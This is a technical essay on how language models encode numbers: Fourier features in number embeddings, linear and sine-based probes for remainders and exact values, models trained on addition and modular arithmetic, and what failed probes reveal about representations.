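The gap between the models is harder to attribute to chance. Under a plain projection to the same number of dimensions, chance would add about the same amount to every model's ratio, whatever the shape of its noise, so it could not produce 23 for the Transformer and 0.29 for the LSTM. The condition numbers are less reliable. Dropping the directions with the least noise raises λ_min, so the 8,569 and the 122 both depend on how many directions Fu and colleagues dropped.

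### Where the overlapping noise could come from

Saying that the Fisher ratio is low is close to saying that the probe fails, because for two classes with Gaussian noise, the ratio completely determines the best accuracy a probe can reach. A causal explanation requires showing why numbers with the same last digit vary in the directions that distinguish one last digit from another.

Token frequency is the simplest explanation, because its signal and noise lie on a single axis. Numbers ending in 0 are more common on average, which separates the class means. But 100 is far more common than 990, though both end in 0, and that difference is within-class noise on the same axis. The Fisher ratio of 0.046 for the raw counts means the last digit accounts for only 4.4% of their variance.

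Suppose a model encodes frequency along one direction of its embeddings and has no other information about last digits. Strengthening this encoding increases Φ_10, but it scales the signal and the noise by the same factor, so their ratio along that direction doesn't improve. This would produce large spikes and a failed probe, as in the LSTM. The exact ratio could differ from 0.046, since a softmax model needs the logarithm of the frequency rather than the raw count.

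Noise is only part of the problem with frequency. If numbers ending in 0 all had the same frequency, numbers ending in 5 all had a lower one, and all other numbers shared a still lower one, the frequency axis would have no noise, but a probe could tell apart only three groups. It would identify the 0s and the 5s and have to guess among the other eight digits, for an accuracy of 30%. A probe therefore needs information beyond roundness to reach high accuracy at T = 10.

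Zhou and colleagues say in the abstract of *FoNE* that number embeddings "primarily reflect" how often each number occurs in text. Even if they are right, this doesn't by itself explain why a probe fails. In GPT-2, a linear function of the embedding accounts for most of the variation in token frequency, yet a probe still recovers the last digit almost perfectly. A probe can ignore the frequency axis if other directions separate the last digits. For the LSTM, we still need to explain why such directions are missing or obscured by noise.

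The Transformer trained on randomly drawn numbers also has Fourier spikes, but the probe fails on it. This model could learn little about the numbers beyond how often each one occurs. The LSTM also has spikes and a failed probe, although its training text contained much more to learn from.

A number's magnitude is another possible source of noise. Each last-digit class spans the range from 0 to 999, so almost all the variation in magnitude is within classes. For the one-coordinate embedding e(n) = n, the Fisher ratio is 0.0001. Embeddings that change smoothly with magnitude therefore have a lot of within-class variance, but this lowers a probe's accuracy only if it overlaps with the last-digit signal.

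Magnitude can even help a probe. Small numbers are more common than large ones, so part of the noise on the frequency axis comes from magnitude. If an embedding also has a separate axis for magnitude, the probe can use it to subtract that part, as it used the second coordinate in the example. Fu and colleagues don't measure how any of their models encodes magnitude, so there is no direct evidence for or against this candidate.

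The missing residual path is the only candidate they tested by intervention. With residual connections, the vector at the top of the stack includes the current token's embedding plus whatever the layers add. The model also uses the embedding table to score the next token, so the score for a number n includes the dot product of the current token's embedding and e(n). This lets word-number pairs shape the table without their influence passing through the LSTM's gates. Without residual connections, the context can affect the final vector only through those gates.

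The residual LSTM's scores loosely fit this mechanism. Its κ is 85 at T = 2 and 39 at T = 10, close to the 86 and 45 of the Transformer trained with one number per segment. This suggests that the LSTM learned from the words around numbers but made less use of other nearby numbers. Two similar scores are weak evidence, though, and other differences in training could produce them.

Path length doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, because the 4-layer LSTM has a much shorter path and its probe still fails. Residual connections aren't sufficient, since the Transformer trained on randomly drawn numbers has them and its probe is at chance. The most likely explanation combines two of the candidates. Without a residual path, the LSTM's table learns little about numbers beyond their frequency, and frequency produces both the spikes and the noise that keeps a probe from using them. If so, the LSTM's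 probe fails more because signal is missing than because there is too much noise.

### Whitening and removing frequency

A large condition number could still cause a probe to fail by making a good direction hard to learn. In the two-coordinate example with independent noise, the ideal logistic-regression weights are 0.02 and 0. With a correlation of 0.999, they are about 10 and −10, because the probe has to magnify a small difference between two large numbers. Researchers usually penalize large weights when they fit a probe, and a strong penalty would keep the weights from reaching those values, so the probe would miss information that is present.

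Whitening, which rescales the embeddings to have equal variance in every direction, would test this possibility. It doesn't change the best possible linear accuracy, because a probe's weights can undo any invertible linear transformation, but it makes low-variance directions easier to use. If whitening raised the LSTM's κ on held-out numbers, the condition number would be part of the cause. If κ stayed at chance, that would favour the explanation that noise hides the signal or that there is no signal.

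With 900 training numbers in 1,024 dimensions, full whitening would place all the training embeddings at equal distances from one another and erase whatever structure they had. Before whitening, a researcher would have to project the embeddings to perhaps 100 or 200 dimensions, using only the training numbers to fit the projection, and check that the test result doesn't depend on the exact number of dimensions.

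Removing the log-frequency direction would show whether frequency produces the LSTM's spikes, and measuring κ again would show whether it also causes the probe to fail. If frequency supplies both the signal and the noise, the spikes should shrink sharply and κ should stay at chance. If frequency was masking a separate last-digit signal, κ should rise. If neither the spikes nor κ changes much, the overlapping noise comes from something else, and the next step would be to remove the directions that best predict a number's magnitude.

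Fu and colleagues report neither test. Both require only the trained embedding table and a few minutes of computing. Running them on the LSTM with and without residual connections would also show whether those connections added new last-digit information or made existing information easier to decode.

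## Models trained only on addition

A probe can also fail because the peaks in a spectrum lie at frequencies unrelated to the remainder being probed. Transformers trained only on addition can develop such peaks. For example, if each number n from 0 to 999 sits on a circle, 37n thousandths of a full turn from the starting point, the spectrum has one sharp peak at frequency 37/1000, plus its mirror image, and the pattern repeats about every 27 numbers. The numbers ending in any given digit spread evenly around the whole circle, so all ten class means lie at the centre, Φ_10 is zero, and a fitted probe for the last digit performs at chance.

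### Nine-digit and three-digit sums

Fu and colleagues trained their 300-million-parameter Transformer from random weights on sums of the form a + b = c. Only the tokens after the equals sign counted towards the loss. They trained for 3 billion tokens per run and used two seeds for each optimizer.

In the nine-digit task, each operand has one to nine digits and so takes up to three tokens. Training with either Muon or AdamW produces sharp peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and κ is nearly perfect at those moduli. Training and test accuracy climb smoothly to near 100%.

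In the three-digit task, the operands and their sum are all below 1,000, so every number is a single token. There are only about 500,000 such sums, and the model goes through them roughly a thousand times. κ stays near chance at every modulus, and the spectrum changes with the optimizer and the seed. Muon produces peaks, but their frequencies don't match the periods of remainders modulo small numbers. With AdamW and one seed, the model memorised its training sums, then suddenly began to get held-out sums right after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, a delayed jump called grokking. With the other seed, the model never fitted all of its training sums, and its test accuracy stayed at chance.

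If the near-chance κ includes the AdamW run that succeeded, that model can add without having linearly separable last digits. This is possible in principle. If each number n has the embedding (n, −n²/2) and the network's final vector is (a + b, 1), the score for n is (a + b)n − n²/2. This is highest at n = a + b, so the embedding table supports exact addition. A ten-class linear classifier can cut this curve into at most 19 runs of consecutive numbers, so it can't get more than 12% of the last digits right.

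Other researchers have also found single-token addition unreliable. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small four-layer Transformers on three-digit addition with ten seeds per setting. With the best training settings, models that wrote the answer digit by digit converged quickly under every seed, while models that wrote it as one token did not. They then varied the input and output formats independently and concluded that the output format drives the difference. The input format seems to matter too, since among their best models with one-token answers, accuracy was 99% when the operands were given as digits and 85% when they were given as single tokens.

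Fu and colleagues' nine-digit models also write three digits at a time, so large output tokens can't be the only obstacle. Their two tasks also differ in the number of available examples. A model can memorise 500,000 sums, but the number of nine-digit sums is practically endless.

Fu and colleagues also fitted a circular probe to the embeddings. It uses a learned linear map to send each embedding to a point in the plane, scales the point to lie on the unit circle, and picks the nearest of ten anchors spaced 36 degrees apart. Its test accuracy for last digits is 84% on a nine-digit model and 11% on a three-digit model. Scaling a point doesn't change which anchor is nearest, so the circular probe is a linear probe restricted to two dimensions.

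The circular probe can't establish that the nine-digit embeddings are "clock-like", as the paper describes them. Suppose a model stored the last digit in ten separate coordinates, with a 1 in the coordinate for the right digit and 0 in the others. All ten digits would be equally far apart and wouldn't form a circle. A linear map could still send each coordinate to its own anchor, so the circular probe would be right every time. Assigning the digits to the anchors in a random order would be a useful control. If accuracy stayed at 84%, the probe would be detecting separable classes rather than a circle.

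### Sums modulo 1,000

Fu and colleagues trace the difference between the two tasks to sums that overflow a token. In 123,456 + 200,789 = 324,245, the last two tokens add up to 1,245, so the model has to write 245 and carry 1. The next token is 123 + 200 + 1 = 324. In general,

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

where a_i, b_i and c_i are the tokens at position i, counted from the right, and the carry γ_i is 0 or 1. In the three-digit task, nothing overflows. As Fu and colleagues point out, its training data look the same whether one reads them as addition modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111.

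Because the embeddings are tied, training adjusts them to help the model score these answers. Fu and colleagues argue that this pushes the embedding table towards high Φ_1000, and therefore towards nontrivial Φ_T for every T that divides 1,000.

A high Φ_1000 doesn't imply a high Φ_T for smaller divisors T, such as 10. With N = 1,000 and T = 1,000, each residue class has one member, so every class mean is just that number's embedding. S_W is therefore zero, and Φ_1000 is N times the total variance of the table. Any table with spread-out embeddings has a high Φ_1000, including the LSTM's and a table of random vectors. Φ_10 is the power at only nine of the 999 frequencies that make up Φ_1000, and the power at those nine can be zero however large the total is. The circle with frequency 37/1000 is a counterexample, even though it repeats exactly every 1,000 numbers. If its radius is 1, Φ_1000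 is 1,000, but Φ_T is zero for every smaller divisor T.

Overflow does not logically require periodic embeddings either. The table (n, −n²/2) also works for sums modulo 1,000 if the network subtracts 1,000 from any sum of 1,000 or more. The case for Fu and colleagues' mechanism therefore depends on their experiments.

One of these experiments compares two tokenizers on six-digit addition. The model shows Fourier peaks and near-perfect probe accuracy at periods 2, 5 and 10 with three-digit tokens, but neither with a tokenizer that makes most six-digit numbers single tokens. This fits their account, but the second tokenizer needs up to a million number tokens instead of a thousand, so each embedding gets on average about a thousandth as much training. The three-digit task avoids this problem because it uses the same thousand tokens as the nine-digit task, but its supply of examples is limited.

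A more direct test would train on single-token sums modulo 1,000, which would add overflow to the three-digit task without changing the vocabulary. Fu and colleagues also do not report a run with separate input and output tables, so the role of tied embeddings is untested. Untying them might change little, because the model would still have to read a_i and b_i from the input table to compute the same sums.

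### Addition modulo a prime

A Fourier peak that matches no small remainder can still be part of a working computation. In the network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered, the inputs a and b range from 0 to 112 and the answer is (a + b) mod 113. Each residue class mod 113 has only one member, so a probe cannot train on some members of a class and test on others. Because 113 is prime, it also has no divisors between 1 and 113 whose remainders a peak could match. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid, 2026) examines the network's five key frequencies, which are 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113. The first has a period of about 8.07 numbers.

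Each frequency k/113 corresponds to a rotation. With ω = 2πk/113, the embedding of a contains cos ωa and sin ωa, and likewise for b. The later layers combine them using the identity

$$\cos \omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

and its counterpart for the sine. The score for each candidate answer c is then proportional to cos ω(a + b − c), which equals 1 when c is the correct remainder.

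With a single frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network widens this small margin by summing several frequencies. With equal weights on the five frequencies, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.59.

A rotation only approximately describes what the trained components do. Fuentes and colleagues fed the network continuous inputs between and around the actual number embeddings and measured the response of its middle layer. An exact rotation would turn a small circle of inputs into another circle, but the trained layer typically turned it into an ellipse about twice as long as it was wide. The network still gets all 12,769 sums right, and the amount of distortion on a given sum is almost unrelated to the margin of the correct answer.

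A network's random starting weights largely determine which frequencies it ends up with. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues tracked circles of different frequencies in the embeddings during training. Only a few survived, and these tended to have a strong initial signal and a large initial gradient. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that frequencies also compete within each neuron of a two-layer network, and that the winner is the one with the largest initial magnitude and the best initial match between its input and output phases. In their account, grokking has three stages. The network first memorises the training sums, and over the next two stages weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) removes the remaining noise and sharpens the surviving frequencies.

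It is less clear why training favours Fourier structure. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that starting a theory by decomposing the weights into Fourier components assumes these are the right components. The paper instead tries to derive them from the statistics of the training data, for a two-layer network trained with some corrupted labels.

Even in this setting, Fourier structure may not guarantee a correct computation. In *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026) trained networks on arithmetic modulo 97 with a penalty that keeps internal vectors close to a fixed length. With the penalty, clear Fourier structure appeared at epoch 2,460, when the networks also began to generalise. Without it, the structure appeared at epoch 34,200, but in a separate comparison the unpenalised network never generalised and had a final test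 accuracy of 1.7%. If both results come from the same runs, those networks had clear Fourier structure but could not do the task.

This work on primes makes the nine-digit result more surprising. A rotation that wraps around correctly at 1,000 must have a frequency of k/1000 for some whole number k. Not counting mirror images, there are 500 such frequencies, and only five of them (k = 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500) are harmonics of period 10. Five frequencies chosen at random would include one of these about 5% of the time. Fu and colleagues found aligned peaks under both optimizers, so something in the task other than overflow at 1,000 must favour last digits.

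One possibility is the way the tokenizer splits numbers. The Llama-3 tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 12345 + 678 = 13023 becomes 123, 45 + 678 = 130, 23. To write the final 23, the model has to add 45 to the last two digits of 678 and drop the hundreds. If the addition models use this tokenizer, as Fu and colleagues' general setup suggests, the formula for c_i is guaranteed to hold only when each operand and the sum have at most three digits, or exactly six or nine. In many other sums, the model has to extract the last one or two digits from a three-digit token, and this gives it a much more direct reason to represent them. Splitting the numbers from the right would remove this need while keeping the overflow, so it would show which of the two matters.

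### Number bases and the Chinese Remainder Theorem

Fu and colleagues also trained models on six-digit addition with numbers written in three different bases.

| Base | Factors | Moduli with perfect probes | Fourier peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 5 | 2, 5, 10 | at those periods |
| 15 | 3 × 5 | 3, 5, 15 | at those periods |
| 16 | 2⁴ | none | at arbitrary frequencies |

The base-15 result is good evidence that the base determines the periods in these models. The text-trained Transformer of the same size was at chance for remainders mod 3, but a model trained on base-15 sums encoded them perfectly.

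Fu and colleagues explain the pattern with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If two numbers p and q have no common factor, the remainders mod p and mod q together determine the remainder mod pq. For example, the only digit that is odd and leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5 is 3. A network can therefore add last digits in base 10 by solving the problem mod 2 and mod 5, then combining the answers. The same method works in base 15 with 3 and 5, but not in base 16, because 16 is a power of 2 and has no such pair of factors.

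The theorem explains why splitting the problem could help in bases 10 and 15, but not why the base-16 model shows no trace of parity. The remainder mod 16 determines whether a number is odd or even, and the parity of a sum depends only on the parities of the operands, so parity can be computed on its own in base 16 just as in base 10. But base 16 has no second, independent problem that would supply the rest of the digit.

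The theorem also fits the base-10 result less well than it seems. Testing a probe on held-out numbers requires several number tokens with the same remainder, so each token must cover more than one digit. With three decimal digits per token, the model computes sums modulo 1,000. The theorem splits 1,000 into 8 and 125, so it predicts remainders mod 8 and mod 125, not mod 2 and mod 5.

Base 16 is also the only prime-power base that Fu and colleagues tried, so its result could have some other cause. Vocabulary size is an unlikely cause, since there would be 3,375 three-digit tokens in base 15 and 4,096 in base 16. Base 9 would be a good further test, because the explanation would be wrong if a model trained on base-9 sums had separable remainders mod 3.

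McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, started from the same hypothesis, but their results weakened it. They trained many networks on addition modulo n, for prime n, composite n and powers of two. For n = 66, which is 2 × 3 × 11, the networks tended to learn frequencies that share a factor with 66. But often a network learned only one such frequency alongside several that didn't divide the modulus, and the neurons for both kinds behaved in much the same way.

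McCracken and colleagues explain that a frequency doesn't need to divide the modulus to be useful. For n = 66, a neuron with frequency 11/66 responds identically to all numbers with the same remainder mod 6. For n = 67, a neuron with frequency 11/67 gives no two numbers exactly the same response, but numbers six apart are only about 5 degrees apart on its circle, so it responds to them almost identically. They call a group of numbers with nearly the same response an approximate coset. By combining several frequencies, a network can identify the right answer without exact cosets. The number of frequencies it needs grows roughly with the logarithm of n, and whether n is prime, composite or a power of two makes little difference.

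This would explain the base-16 model's arbitrary peaks without the Chinese Remainder Theorem, if the model did learn to add. It also suggests that networks are only slightly more likely to learn frequencies that divide the modulus. That tendency is too weak to explain why the nine-digit models' peaks fall at periods 2, 5 and 10 under both optimizers, so the cause is still unknown.

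## What a low probe score shows about a representation

The models trained on three-digit sums score near chance on every probe for remainders, and so does the LSTM trained on text. It is tempting to conclude that these models don't represent remainders. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. A linear probe fitted to most of the number embeddings predicts n mod T no better than chance for the rest.
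2. If the embeddings contained information about n mod T, the probe would beat chance.
3. So the embeddings contain no information about n mod T.
4. If a model represents n mod T, its embeddings contain information about it.
5. Therefore, the model does not represent n mod T.

Premise 2 is false, and number embeddings provide unusually clear counterexamples. Premise 4 is doubtful, because a network can compute a remainder in its later layers from an embedding that only identifies the number. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reports a consensus among researchers who use probes that a negative result is weak evidence of absence and shows only that the property is not linearly decodable where the researcher looked.

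### Information and accessibility

The number embeddings in a trained table are probably all different. Each embedding therefore determines its number, and the number determines every remainder. A lookup table that pairs embeddings with last digits would always be right for the Transformer, the LSTM and a thousand random vectors. In Shannon's sense, all three sets of vectors contain the 3.32 bits (log₂ 10) needed to specify a last digit. Even the raw token counts contain this information, provided that no two numbers have the same count.

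Shannon's measure gives the same answer for every table because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with intercepted messages in code. The messages contain full information about the enemy's plans, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors that the reader is able to use. If f[x](y) is the probability that a predictor f assigns to the answer y after seeing x, then

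$$H_V(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big],\qquad I_V(X\to Y)=H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_V(Y\mid X).$$

Usable information is the difference between the lowest average loss that predictors in V can reach without x and the lowest they can reach with it. It equals Shannon's mutual information when V contains every possible function, and measures the information a linear probe can use when V contains only linear classifiers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same definition to neural networks and notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but little usable information.

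Usable information can also increase through computation, unlike Shannon information. Decoding a message makes it far more useful without adding to what it contains. Similarly, the later layers of a network can make a remainder much easier to read, even though they can't add to the information that an embedding has about its number. This makes premise 4 doubtful.

Allowing only linear classifiers does not by itself make the measure informative for number embeddings. The embeddings have more coordinates than there are numbers in the table, so a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of the whole table with as much confidence as desired. The usable information is therefore again 3.32 bits, even for random vectors. The scores from Fu and colleagues are informative because they come from held-out numbers, so they measure structure that numbers with the same remainder share.

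### Few training numbers for many dimensions

Held-out scoring removes this false success, but the probe is still in a difficult position, because the number of training examples is close to the number of dimensions (900 against 1,024 for the Transformer, and about 737 against 768 for GPT-2). The effect is easiest to calculate for ordinary linear regression on Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all d directions. Suppose the training targets contain random noise with variance σ², and n is the number of training examples. The noise then adds an average error to predictions on new inputs of

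$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}\ \ (n>d+1)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n-1}\ \ (d>n+1),$$

where the second formula applies to the exact fit with the smallest weights. For n = 900 and d = 1,024, the added error is 7.3σ². Reducing the embeddings to 100 dimensions would bring it down to about σ²/8, though at the risk of discarding signal. Logistic regression follows different formulas, but it also becomes unstable when there are so few examples per dimension. A weak last-digit signal could therefore be present and still not survive the fitting. The Transformer's signal survives it easily.

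### Scale and regularisation

The theory of usable information supports the usual practice of penalising large weights in a probe. Xu and colleagues bound the difference between the usable information measured on a sample and its true value. For linear predictors, the bound depends on the sample size and the lengths of the input and weight vectors, but not on the number of dimensions, so keeping the weights small tightens it even for a probe in 1,024 dimensions.

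The penalty also makes the score depend on the scale of the embeddings. Doubling every embedding halves the weights needed for the same predictions, so a penalty on squared weights falls to a quarter of its size. The same penalty setting can therefore be strong for one model and weak for another.

Unequal variance across directions matters more. In ridge regression, the penalised form of linear regression, the penalty multiplies the fitted weight along each principal axis of the inputs by

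$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\lambda},$$

where s² is the variance along that axis and λ is the strength of the penalty. Take a penalty that removes 1% of the weight along the axis with the most variance. If the variances differ by a factor of 122, the condition number reported for the Transformer's within-class noise, 45% of the weight survives along the axis with the least variance. With the LSTM's 8,569, only 1% survives. A last-digit signal in the LSTM's low-variance directions could disappear from a probe that works well on the Transformer.

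Fu and colleagues do not say how strongly they penalised the probe's weights or whether they rescaled the embeddings first. The LSTM's low Fisher ratio is only a partial check, because calculating it may have discarded the same low-variance directions that a penalty hides from the probe.

Repeating the LSTM probe with a range of penalties would take little compute and would show whether the penalty caused the low score, as long as the researcher chose the penalty without looking at the test scores.

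### Remainders that one probe misses and another finds

Fu and colleagues' scores contradict a weaker form of premise 2, that a probe's score measures how much the embeddings encode. At T = 5, the Transformer's five-class probe has a κ of 63.5, but merging the ten-class probe's answers in pairs predicts the remainder mod 5 with an accuracy of at least 86.9%, or a κ of 83.6. The actual accuracy could be higher, because some wrong last digits still give the right remainder, such as 2 for a number ending in 7.

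The same reasoning applies to remainders mod 6, because a number's parity and its remainder mod 3 together determine its remainder mod 6. In three of the released models, the parity probe is essentially perfect, so combining it with the three-class probe gives the correct remainder mod 6 whenever the three-class probe is correct.

| Model | T | κ of the direct probe (%) | κ guaranteed by other probes (%) |
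|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Muon) | 5 | 63.5 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 | 35.2 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 60.6 | 79.0 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 6 | 53.4 | 58.8 |

The direct probe understates what is linearly available in all four cases, although it was trained for exactly the question at hand.

The circle with period 10 is an extreme case at T = 5. The two digits in each class, such as 2 and 7, lie at opposite points, so all five class means fall at the centre and a fitted five-class probe performs at chance. The odd-numbered frequencies (1/10, 3/10, 5/10, 7/10 and 9/10), including parity at 5/10, help to identify the last digit but are within-class noise at T = 5.

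Parity would not lower a five-class probe's accuracy if it had its own direction in the embedding space, since the probe could give that direction zero weight. The 16-point gap in accuracy suggests that some of the odd-numbered frequencies overlap with the directions that distinguish remainders mod 5.

Merging a ten-class probe's outputs into fewer classes does not always give the best result. For parity, the Transformer's ten-class probe guarantees only 86.9%, while the direct two-class probe reaches 98%. The sensible estimate is the best result from any fairly tested probe, and even that is a lower bound on what can be decoded. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formally states that two representations must differ if a probe gives different outputs for them, but may still differ if the outputs are the same, unless the probe preserves all the information it reads.

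### Scores below chance

GPT-2 XL has a κ of −12.8 at T = 7, which corresponds to an accuracy of 3.3%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The probe got about 27 of 819 numbers right, while guessing would get 117. This shortfall is nine standard deviations, which chance can't explain. A probe that is never right would have a κ of −16.7, the lowest possible at T = 7.

Fu and colleagues don't explain why such scores are negative. One possible explanation, inferred here, is that neighbouring numbers have similar embeddings. If so, the scores should depend on whether neighbours share a remainder. A number's neighbours here are those reached by adding or subtracting 1, 10 or 100. The table shows how much each upward step changes the remainder for each modulus.

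| T | Adding 1 | Adding 10 | Adding 100 | κ for GPT-2 XL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 99.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 98.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 77.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −10.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −8.7 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −12.8 |

At T = 7, the three upward steps change the remainder by 1, 3 and 2, and the three downward steps by 6, 4 and 5. A number's six neighbours therefore have the six wrong remainders, one each. A probe that assigns a new number the remainder of similar training numbers will almost always be wrong. At T = 10 and T = 5, steps of 10 and 100 preserve the remainder, so the same method gives correct answers.

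Cross-validation could also produce negative scores, because any chance imbalance in the test numbers is reversed in the training numbers. But this would affect every table of embeddings, and the LSTM's κ is only 0, −1 and −1 at T = 3, 7 and 9. The strongly negative scores occur in models whose embeddings have clear numerical structure. GPT-2 XL's κ of −12.8 is therefore evidence of an orderly arrangement of numbers that does not group them by remainder mod 7. A table without usable structure would give a κ like the LSTM's −1.

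The pattern of the probe's errors would test this explanation. At T = 9, all six steps raise or lower the remainder by exactly one, so the wrong answers should cluster on the two remainders next to the correct one. If they are spread evenly over all eight wrong remainders, the explanation is wrong.

### Decoding exact values with sine waves

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, tried to recover the number itself instead of a remainder. They gave LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits, and fitted ridge regressions from the models' hidden states to the logarithm of each number. The predictions correlated very highly with the true values at every layer, but fewer than half of them came within 1% of the true value.

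These two results are compatible. Over a range from 10 to nearly 10 billion, a regression that explains 99% of the variance in the logarithm is still typically off by a factor of 1.8, and if the errors areGanssian, only about 1% of its predictions fall within 1% of the true value. To explain the imprecision, Zhu and colleagues considered that the models might use a nonlinear code or might encode numbers imprecisely. They also trained small neural networks with a hidden layer of 256 units as probes, found no clear advantage over the linear probes, and concluded from this that models encode numbers linearly or nearly so.

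Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, blamed the probe. They worked with the input embeddings of 0 to 999 in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Since a table has only one embedding per number, a standard classifier with one class per number is useless here. If 42 is held out, the classifier has never seen an example of the class "42" and has no weights for it. They compared four designs that can produce an answer for a number absent from training:

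- a linear regression whose output is the number
- a linear regression whose output is the number's logarithm
- a classifier whose weights for each number come from that number's binary digits
- a classifier whose weights for each number come from sines and cosines of that number at a range of frequencies.

The researchers tested each design with 20-fold cross-validation and counted an answer as correct only if it was exactly the right integer. The two classifiers chose only among the training numbers during training, but among all thousand numbers in the test. As controls, the probes were also run on random Gaussian vectors and on the real embeddings in shuffled order, and accuracy was zero on both. The shuffled control matters more because it keeps the embeddings and removes only their relation to numerical order.

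The sine-based classifier recovered exact values with near-perfect accuracy for every model except OLMo 2 32B, and it consistently beat the other three designs. Kadlčík and colleagues list only four numbers that it decoded wrongly in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model: 0, 4, 977 and 999.

This classifier is still linear in the embedding. Let s(n) be the list of sines and cosines for a candidate number n, and let W_in and W_out be the two matrices that training adjusts. The candidate's score for an embedding x is

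$$\text{score}_n(x)=\big(W_{\text{out}}\,s(n)\big)\cdot\big(W_{\text{in}}\,x\big)=w_n\cdot x,\qquad w_n=W_{\text{in}}^{\top}W_{\text{out}}\,s(n).$$

As in any linear classifier, each candidate has a weight vector w_n, but all thousand weight vectors come from the same two matrices. The probe therefore determines the weights for 42 from what it learns on 41 and 43. Its advantage is that it assumes how numbers relate to one another, which a general-purpose neural network probe would have to learn from a few hundred examples.

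Linear regression fails partly because the test is strict: a prediction must round to the exact integer. If its errors have a standard deviation of 5, regression explains 99.97% of the variance over the range 0 to 999 but rounds to the right integer only 8% of the time. Knowing the last digit can correct an estimate. For example, if an estimate of 436 is off by less than 5 and the last digit is 8, the number must be 438. Sine waves of different periods supply both the rough size of the number and the fine detail.

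Kadlčík and colleagues overstate their result when they present it as contradicting the finding that models encode numbers linearly. They tested input embeddings of single-token numbers, while Zhu and colleagues tested hidden states for much longer numbers in models that read them digit by digit. A model can also have both a direction for magnitude and periodic features. The result from Kadlčík and colleagues does show that a poor score from a regression probe is no evidence that the embeddings are imprecise.

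It also gives the clearest counterexample to premise 2. On Llama-3.2-1B, the linear probe for remainders mod 7 has an accuracy of 8% (κ = −7.1). Decoding the number with the sine-based probe and dividing by 7 would give the right remainder for at least 996 of the thousand numbers. This doesn't show that the model has grouped numbers by their remainder mod 7, because the researcher does the division, and the low κ is good evidence that the model hasn't. But the embeddings contain the remainder, in a form that carries over to numbers the probe has never seen.

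Štefánik and colleagues extended the method to hidden layers, using numbers from ordinary recipes, medical codes, dated documents and word problems. They tested the probes on numbers absent from the probes' training data, not just on new sentences. Their new probe learns the frequency, amplitude and phase of each sine wave directly. Both sine-based probes exceeded 80% accuracy in nearly all their tests and 90% in most. The weakest results came mainly from the first and last layers. Regularising the probes' weights improved accuracy on held-out numbers.

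They also compared their probe with TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that translates a hidden state into the model's eventual output probabilities. The test used numbers split over several tokens and tried to recover the earlier tokens from the last token's vector. The sine-based probe recovered the immediately preceding token 99% of the time. TunedLens recovered number tokens at most about half the time, and never after two steps. A researcher with only TunedLens would have concluded that the model does not retain most of a long number.

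Štefánik and colleagues' description of these representations as "almost perfectly universal" needs some qualification. One piece of evidence is that the same 63 frequencies are strongest in every model's number embeddings. They chose 63 because it was the largest count with perfect agreement, so the choice guaranteed a perfect match, though agreement for other tokens was much lower at the same cutoff. The study covers only Transformers from three families, none with more than 30 billion parameters.

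### Control tasks, floors and ceilings

Probing became popular between about 2016 and 2019, when researchers built up a large catalogue of information present in models' activations (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The main worry then was that probes found too much. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed testing for this by measuring selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task where each word has a random label. A probe that does well on random labels is memorising words, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about the representation. In tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than neural network probes of similar accuracy.

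*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. One of its probes reached 74% on a random-label task, although other tests suggested that this probe learned little by itself. A representation that identifies a word also determines any label attached to that word, random or not. Number embeddings likewise identify each number, so they determine any label assigned to it.

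Random labels are of little use as a control when the probe is tested on numbers held out of training. The probe can't predict a random label for a number it hasn't seen, so the control score is always near chance, and selectivity reduces to what κ already measures. A useful control has to preserve some structure that the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for hidden states from different positions in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, so a probe that only detects position scores no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

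The equivalent for remainders mod 4 would be to shuffle the labels among the even numbers and, separately, among the odd numbers. This preserves parity but removes any other relation between the numbers and their labels. A probe that detects parity perfectly would score a κ of about 33 on the shuffled labels, compared with the Transformer's 34.9 on the real labels.

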